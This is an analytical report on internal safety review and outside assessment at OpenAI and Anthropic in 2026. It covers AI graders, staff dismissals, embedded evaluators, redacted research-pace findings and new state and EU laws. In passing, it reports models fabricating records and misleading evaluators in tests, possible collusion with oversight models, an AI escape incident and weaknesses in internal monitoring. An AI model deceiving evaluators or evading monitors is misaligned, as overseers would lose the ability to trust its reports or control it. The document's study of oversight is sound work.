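AI models now produce some of the evidence for internal reviews by carrying out attacks, grading transcripts and summarising results. If the model under review, or a closely related model, does the grading, it may share the blind spots that caused a failure or have a reason to hide it. OpenAI's framework lists collusion with oversight models among the abilities the company studies. Models have fabricated records and misled evaluators in tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. These tests do not show that a model has falsified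 a safety case, but they are a good reason to check AI-written evidence.

Models' estimates can differ widely even when the models are honest. thezvi reported that Claude Opus 4.6 estimated AI would have sped up research progress by about 9%, while GPT-5.4-Pro estimated about 30%. Both figures are far below the 100% threshold in Anthropic's policy, but if the estimates were closer to it, the choice of grader could determine whether the threshold was met.

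People can check an AI grader by rereading a random sample of the transcripts it passed. Suppose a model grades 1,000 transcripts, 20 of which contain serious misbehaviour, and catches only ten of the 20. It passes the other 990 transcripts, including the ten it should have caught. Rereading 100 of these at random gives a person about a two in three chance of finding at least one missed failure, and rereading 300 raises the chance to about 97%. This is a small task compared with preparing a safety case that depends on the grader, so a company has little excuse for skipping it.

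An outsider should be suspicious of a report that does not say which model graded the tests or how often people agreed with its grades. An outsider should also be suspicious if a report drops a test that appeared in earlier reports without explaining why.

### Dependence on the company

Reviewers who own shares in their employer lose money if delaying a release lowers the shares' value. Until 2024, OpenAI also required departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned. For many, these shares were most of their wealth. The terms became public after Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, and OpenAI then dropped them. The restriction was deliberate, but it applied to all departing staff, not only those who worked on safety.

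Reporting lines create a similar dependence. In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations under one vice president as Heidecke, by then head of safety, left the company (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the merger would give safety engineers a say much earlier in model development, product design and launch decisions (Yeniçağ, *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*). Earlier involvement is valuable, as Britain's offshore regulator found when safety cases reached it too late to affect a design. But the safety staff now answer to Mia Glaese, who is also responsible for research and may have to choose between a reviewer's objection and a research deadline.

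#### The Preparedness team

The Financial Times reported that at the end of July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this. A spokesperson told The Next Web that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

The two accounts overlap more than the denial suggests. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not dispute that it had given responsibility for biological and cyber risks to senior staff in existing teams. The accounts differ on whether these people still form one team. The team's former leader, Dylan Scandinaro, had moved after about five months to study the implications of self-improving AI systems.

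There is a reasonable case for spreading the work. Colleagues can file warnings with a central team and then forget them, whereas an expert who sits with the engineers can get a problem fixed. But a single team can see how several moderate risks combine, and everyone knows whom to blame if it misses something. The Next Web also reported that OpenAI called the change streamlining and made it ahead of a planned stock market listing, when a company wants to look lean.

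The evidence does not show that OpenAI reorganised the team to avoid an unwelcome finding. Days after the reported break-up, the company concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level and slowed its own work on the model, so someone was still making these judgments. The more likely danger is that repeated reorganisations gradually weaken review. OpenAI had already dissolved two other teams concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and with each reorganisation some knowledge of what the last team was worried about is lost.

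A company can also keep a team but deprive it of resources. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported that the team received only about 1% to 2%. Outsiders judging whether a company values its reviewers should therefore ask about the reviewers' staff and computing power as well as their place on the organisation chart.

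#### The dismissal of three researchers

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had handled sensitive information outside its procedures, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

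Korbak was the main technical contact for METR when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said the only reason OpenAI gave for firing him was how he had communicated with METR, and that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni denied leaking intellectual property. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reported that the three wrote that they had dealt with outside groups in coordination with board members and senior executives, and that Wang had told an executive after accidentally opening a sensitive email.

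OpenAI replied that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter described. In its full statement, published in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would continue to forgive good-faith mistakes. It declined to discuss details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

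Public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI had tolerated a good deal of criticism from these employees. Thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a post Korbak wrote before the dismissals, saying that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. This counts somewhat against the idea that he was fired for criticism alone. But if Korbak's account is accurate, privacy is a weak reason for withholding details from the employees themselves. A company also has to protect its secrets, and a commitment to safety would not exempt a researcher who did leak them.

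The dismissals could discourage other reviewers even if OpenAI had good grounds. Colleagues who do not know which conduct led to the dismissals may avoid outside evaluators altogether. The letter raised this fear and asked OpenAI not to use the dismissals as a pretext for abandoning its plans, announced in November, to bring in outside assessors.

An outsider could track how many reviewers leave within a year of raising a serious objection, and whether anyone independent of management examined why they left. One departure proves little, but a pattern would be hard to explain by chance.

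### Culture

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, resigned and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

OpenAI releases a system, finds its problems and strengthens the safeguards, an approach it calls iterative deployment. David Robinson argued that this makes periodic failures inevitable, and that the failures grow as the models become more capable. He described a safety approach that starts with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise", as quoted in Mint. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of backup and slower planning, according to Voice of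 Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. He also thought stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies.

OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or withheld models when necessary. Its decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra five days before the essay appeared gives this reply some support. But the company was already working under tighter rules when it created the gap that led to September's escape.

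Robinson's testimony is valuable because he saw the reports for many launches, including those that caused no scandal. But it is one person's judgment, and he acknowledged hiring a public relations firm. The accounts of his essay describe haste and overconfidence, not a falsified report, so they are evidence of drift. Drift can also happen when staff do not know their company's commitments and so cannot notice when it departs from them. A former employee told Obsolete in 2025, "I could never really tell what we had promised".

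An anonymous survey can measure a company's culture, which is hard for outsiders to do. Boeing's 2016 survey revealed pressure on the employees who acted for the regulator years before most people had heard of MCAS. An AI developer could ask its reviewers every year whether they feel pressured and publish the answers.

### Defences

A fixed minimum testing period would stop managers from choosing a launch date first and fitting the tests into whatever time remains. OpenAI launched or planned a new Astra model in each of September, October and November 2026, so a month of testing for each would have taken up most of the time between them. The main objection is this delay, which would also hold up urgent repairs. Managers could evade the rule by starting the testing period before the model is finished. A better rule would start the period when the final model is ready, restart it after any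 significant change, and require a minimum amount of expert work. It could exempt changes that only tighten safeguards.

Jonas Schuett, who researches the governance of AI companies, has argued that frontier developers need an internal audit function. In many large companies, the managers who take risks form a first line of defence and the specialists who monitor those risks form a second. Internal auditors check whether both are doing their jobs and report directly to the board. At an AI developer, auditors could establish whether the released version was the one tested, whether anyone had dropped a planned test, and whether executives had recorded the objections they overrode. They would not have to decide whether a model is dangerous.

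Auditors are good at detecting drift because they compare what a company does with what it wrote down. They could also give OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee information independent of the executives it oversees. Schuett acknowledges that auditors slow a company down and that senior managers can capture them too. Auditors may also check only the paperwork, a problem with railway safety cases that the former inspector described to the Ladbroke Grove inquiry. An audit team would need people who can read a red-team log and tell whether the attackers really tried.

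Protected reporting is better at exposing manipulation. OpenAI and Anthropic both let employees report possible breaches of their frameworks. But drift may break no rule, so employees also need to be able to report that reviews are getting weaker, and to trust that they will be protected if they do. A company could require written reasons and a board committee's approval before it dismisses anyone who reviews its models. In the case of the three researchers, such a committee could have examined the evidence in confidence, without OpenAI having to publish it or ask people to trust its account.

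Publishing reviewers' dissent would make it harder for a company to hide that it had used evidence selectively. Anthropic published its Stress-Testing team's criticism of its first sabotage report, and OpenAI requires a dissenting report on the safety cases for its reinforcement learning runs. Companies that can choose which dissent to publish will probably publish the mild kind. To prevent this, they would have to commit in advance to publishing any serious objection that remained at the time of release, with secrets removed and the author's name withheld on request. A reviewer might still write an objection because the procedure calls for one, and Nemeth's experiments suggest that colleagues would find it less persuasive than a sincere one. But a specific prediction of harm is useful whatever its author's motives, because readers can later check whether it came true.

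## Outside assessors and legal duties

Executives find it harder to ignore an internal review when outsiders can check its evidence and tell the public what they found. Outsiders need access to do this, and the company usually decides how much they get. Laws can also force a company to disclose its reasoning, or punish it for breaking published promises.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with nearly the same access as employees. The agreements they signed that autumn differ considerably.

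### What the assessors can see

Anthropic's arrangement came first. In October it gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those its own risk assessment teams use, CNA reported. METR may publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without the company's approval, but Anthropic can redact some material, such as customer data, privileged information and certain details of how it builds its models.

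OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The commentator thezvi quotes many of the terms, which give each organisation a separate and fairly narrow task.

| Assessor | Task | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with tools like those of Anthropic's risk teams | No prior approval, limited redactions |
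| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, records and staff | OpenAI may redact confidential information and must confirm some of what employees say |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run so far | Samples of the model at different stages, its work and monitoring records | OpenAI may redact confidential information |
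| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models, test results and safety case documents | No public results about models that only staff use |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access" to models and systems | Will publish some findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo will examine the four claims about subversion that it earlier said a developer should be able to make, and it plans two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions.

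Under a stricter rule for conversations, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitor for a week. If the logs show the gap, Apollo can report it. If there are no logs and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of a published report, but it also makes it harder to report that managers rushed a test or discouraged an objection, because logs seldom record such things.

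Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that in many cases OpenAI can also approve each member of an assessor's team and choose which of its employees they speak to. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. An employee worried about a launch therefore cannot use Apollo as a confidential channel.

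METR has more freedom within its task at OpenAI, where it can set its own priorities and design its own experiments. But OpenAI acknowledged that the task is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. In October METR had written that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on the two organisations agreeing on its scope.

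The agreements give assessors more time than they had before. Three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident spent only six days at OpenAI, over three visits. They had so much material to read that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. METR and Redwood Research each sent an employee to test OpenAI's internal monitoring for three weeks, and in October METR reported that the two employees had found several new weaknesses.

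#### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Thezvi welcomed the agreements but thought they clearly fell short of Sam Altman's pledge of "employee-like access". They are short pilots, the four assessors cannot read OpenAI's Slack messages, and none of them is assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety rules. The last gap matters most for deployment decisions. Transluce may partly fill it in early 2027, when it and OpenAI plan a follow-up assessment that includes how test results inform decisions to release a model.

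The three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed also criticised the terms. Tomek Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Mikita Balesni recalled that, shortly before leaving the company, he watched outside evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" The three researchers are in dispute with OpenAI, but Korbak had worked directly with outside investigators and knew what they needed.

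OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The company also said the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro.

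OpenAI may well be meeting that commitment while falling short of Altman's pledge. Unlike ordinary employees, the assessors need the company to approve each staff member they talk to. Anthropic's terms look closer to the original idea, though the public knows them mainly from Anthropic's own description. A harder test of those terms will come when METR wants to publish something Anthropic would prefer to keep private.

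### Money and independence

An assessor that needs a company's fees has a reason to soften its findings. METR avoids this problem because it is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. AI companies do give it access to models and free use of them, which METR also uses for its own research and engineering, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

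METR still depends on companies to give it access. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that, for this reason, critics doubt METR can act as a check on Anthropic, and contrasted its position with the strict independence of bank examiners. A bank cannot dismiss its examiner after a bad report, whereas Anthropic could decline to renew METR's access. METR could then tell the public, however, and Anthropic would have to explain itself.

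According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve models, and thezvi compared the arrangement to contract work. The work may make a model safer without helping the public much in judging whether OpenAI should have deployed it.

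The field is also small. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board. Nothing suggests that this has affected a METR assessment, but organisations that review AI companies need rules for such relationships.

### Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers

Anthropic has set rules for who may review its Risk Reports. The reviewing organisation, the people who carry out the review and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone at the company. Reviewers need experience with tests of dangerous abilities and with the ways such tests can mislead. They should also have reasons to be candid, so Anthropic rules out teams whose success depends entirely on continued work with it and similar companies.

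Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting its board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. This is a better safeguard than the arrangement at Boeing, which both chose and managed the engineers who acted for its regulator. But the trustees are part of Anthropic's own governance, so the company as a whole still chooses who examines it.

The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic may withhold material from them only to obey the law or protect its legal rights. They assess the reasoning, name the claims they disagree with and judge whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. They may publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of how Anthropic behaved during the review. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have usually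 made their decision by then. Anthropic hopes to move the outside review ahead of the board's and says it may later require this.

The policy requires this review only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits too much for readers to meaningfully judge Anthropic's conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. The Trust can request a review in other cases, though that review may stay private.

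Anthropic therefore decides whether its own model has triggered the main requirement. It has voluntarily invited METR to review several reports, so it does not seem to be avoiding scrutiny altogether. But a company can limit a voluntary review to the sections it chooses, while a compulsory review must cover the whole report.

About once a year, Anthropic commissions a separate outside check of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The checkers could find a skipped step, but they do not judge whether the company's decisions were sound.

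### METR's report on the pace of Anthropic's research

A METR report from November 2026 shows how these rules work when the company and an outsider might disagree. From 12 August to 29 October, four METR researchers studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They examined test scores for unreleased models, data on computing and staff numbers, surveys, and spending on AI agents, and held about 15 interviews. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

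METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index, which combines many tests, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

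METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's rough estimate that AI use accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Employees who used the most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into answering informal polls and one person's speed does not carry over to a whole company. In a review that May, METR had already criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a small, poorly framed staff survey.

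#### Whether Anthropic crossed its threshold

Anthropic's policy offers two ways to cross the threshold. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or progress could show "dramatic acceleration". For the second, three things have to be true:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the pace it would otherwise expect, and double the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI contributed much to research.
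- The automation of research could plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The policy defines doubling as two years' progress in one year. If a year at the normal pace makes training effectively 9 times as powerful, a year at double the pace makes it 81 times as powerful (9 × 9). A year at 1.9 times the normal pace would make it about 65 times as powerful (9^1.9).

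METR's findings fit the second and third conditions fairly well. METR estimated that AI accounts for 80% of the increase in pace, or about 0.7 of the additional 0.9 if the old pace is 1 and the new one is 1.9. It also saw no evidence of an obstacle that would significantly limit progress over the next 12 months, though it was not confident about this.

The first condition is closer to being met, since the estimate of 1.9 is just below 2. If the confidence interval is a rough guide to the odds, the true figure has about a 40% chance of being 2 or more. METR warned that the index may exaggerate progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace should be 20% higher, the estimate falls to about 1.6. But the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects, so if the company foresees further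 acceleration, it need not wait for the index to reach 2.

Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. This was a personal view, and Cotra had not worked on METR's report or seen the unredacted version. Anthropic had said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The small difference between these positions could determine whether Anthropic's policy requires an outside review.

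#### The missing evidence

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgment about what it shows.

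Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish said that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and that publishing it could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

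The second reason is serious, since a detailed account of what speeds up AI research would help every rival. But both reasons favour removing the same evidence, so outsiders cannot tell how much Anthropic removed for safety and how much for profit. Anthropic could reduce this doubt by showing the full report to people who do not compete with it. In a later post, thezvi backed a suggestion that Congress should subpoena the company.

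Redactions on this scale are avoidable. METR ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that, apart from exceptions it noted, nothing redacted was important to its conclusions. That assessment concerned misaligned AI agents, a subject on which companies may have fewer trade secrets to protect. The embedded METR team also works under a separate agreement that allows redaction on narrower grounds. If the team studies the pace of research again, the public should learn how narrow those grounds are in practice.

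METR could correct Anthropic's public account even with the redactions. After comparing the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and other internal data, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", which an ordinary reader could not have discovered. It is less clear whether METR affected any decision. Anthropic delayed a training run later in November, but it gave security and alignment as its reasons.

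McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stood against its policy. By early December, Anthropic does not appear to have decided whether the threshold had been met. It did announce a trial in which it will wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using that model for research into more capable successors.

### What the laws require

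Four sets of rules in Europe and the United States now make parts of this voluntary system mandatory. None of them requires a developer to get an official's approval before releasing a frontier model.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a full review. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They must assess the most serious risks before putting a model on the European market and send a report to the EU's AI Office. They must also have independent evaluators test the model, unless it is at least as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find anyone qualified. The public may see only summaries. Under the Act, the European Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal, but developers do not need its approval to release one. These duties concern models on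 the market, so a model that only a developer's staff will ever use can fall outside them.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework explains how the company meets the European code and California's law. OpenAI updates its report on a model sold in Europe if it has good reason to think the original argument no longer holds. For its most capable models, it also considers an update every six months. It can skip that update if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, an exception that could apply often because OpenAI releases models so frequently. Like the Preparedness Framework, the document lets OpenAI decide when to consult outside experts.

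California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on public disclosure. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and issue a report when they release a new frontier model. They must disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. The law also covers internal deployment, through private reports to a state office. It protects employees who report serious dangers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

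New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar approach. It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers, so executives may worry more about the publicity. The law does not require an independent audit. Because it draws heavily on California's law, companies' frameworks in New York should also cover the risks of internal use.

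Illinois has gone further. Its law, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require this. An annual audit will usually come too late to stop a particular release. But auditors could review a year's decisions and count how often executives overrode a reviewer, a figure no developer regularly publishes. Whether they also examine internal deployment will probably depend on how much of it a company's framework covers.

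#### The power to refuse

In his November essay, Amodei proposed that American law should require more than publication. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that developers would have to assess risks when they start training a new frontier model, when their staff start using it, and before release. Government agencies or auditors they approve would test the models, and officials could block training, internal use or release if the risk to society was unacceptable.

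Amodei also wants the law to require embedded evaluators and a wait of about 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much more capable model to improve its successor. Officials could extend the wait. Federal law would set a minimum, and states could in most cases add stricter rules.

These proposals would give American officials something like the power Britain's offshore regulator has over oil platforms, and extend it to the stage at which the Hugging Face incident happened. The regulator would need enough skilled staff to use that power quickly. Amodei's company would have to obey the same rules, which makes the proposals more credible, but rules that slow everyone down can help a company that is already ahead.

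### Enforcing published promises

Two American cases may show whether a company faces consequences when it falls short of its published safety promises. One is California's lawsuit against OpenAI. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control".

An incident alone does not prove that a company broke a promise, because a developer can follow its published rules and still have an accident. California's case will be a stronger test of such promises if the state can show that OpenAI did not do something it said it would do. In that case, the emails in which employees warned executives about poor monitoring could be important evidence of what the company knew. The vaguer parts of OpenAI's framework would help its defence, because it is hard to prove that a company broke a rule that lets its leaders make a "holistic judgment".

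The Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer protection agency, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed the two companies over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and to changes in how the company designs its models.

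The FTC is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices. To show deception, it generally has to prove that a company misled consumers about something likely to affect their choices. A false claim about the safeguards in a product people pay for fits this standard better than a promise about how staff will test an unreleased model, since few customers have read such a promise. The agency could argue that people choose a company partly for its reputation for safety, and Anthropic has often presented itself as the more careful developer.

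Both cases could also produce evidence that embedded assessors cannot get. Apollo has to work without OpenAI's Slack messages, but a court can order a company to hand over relevant messages, and the FTC can demand documents and question executives under oath. Investigators usually use these powers after something has gone wrong, so they are a poor way to stop a dangerous release. They may influence the next deployment decision mainly because executives expect a lawyer to read the reviewers' objections one day.

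Enforcement could also lead companies to promise less. A developer that risks a penalty for breaking a precise commitment has a reason to replace "will" with "may", or to call its commitments goals, as Anthropic already does in its safety roadmap. Laws that set minimum duties, such as the Illinois audit requirement, avoid this problem because a company cannot remove those duties by rewriting its policy.
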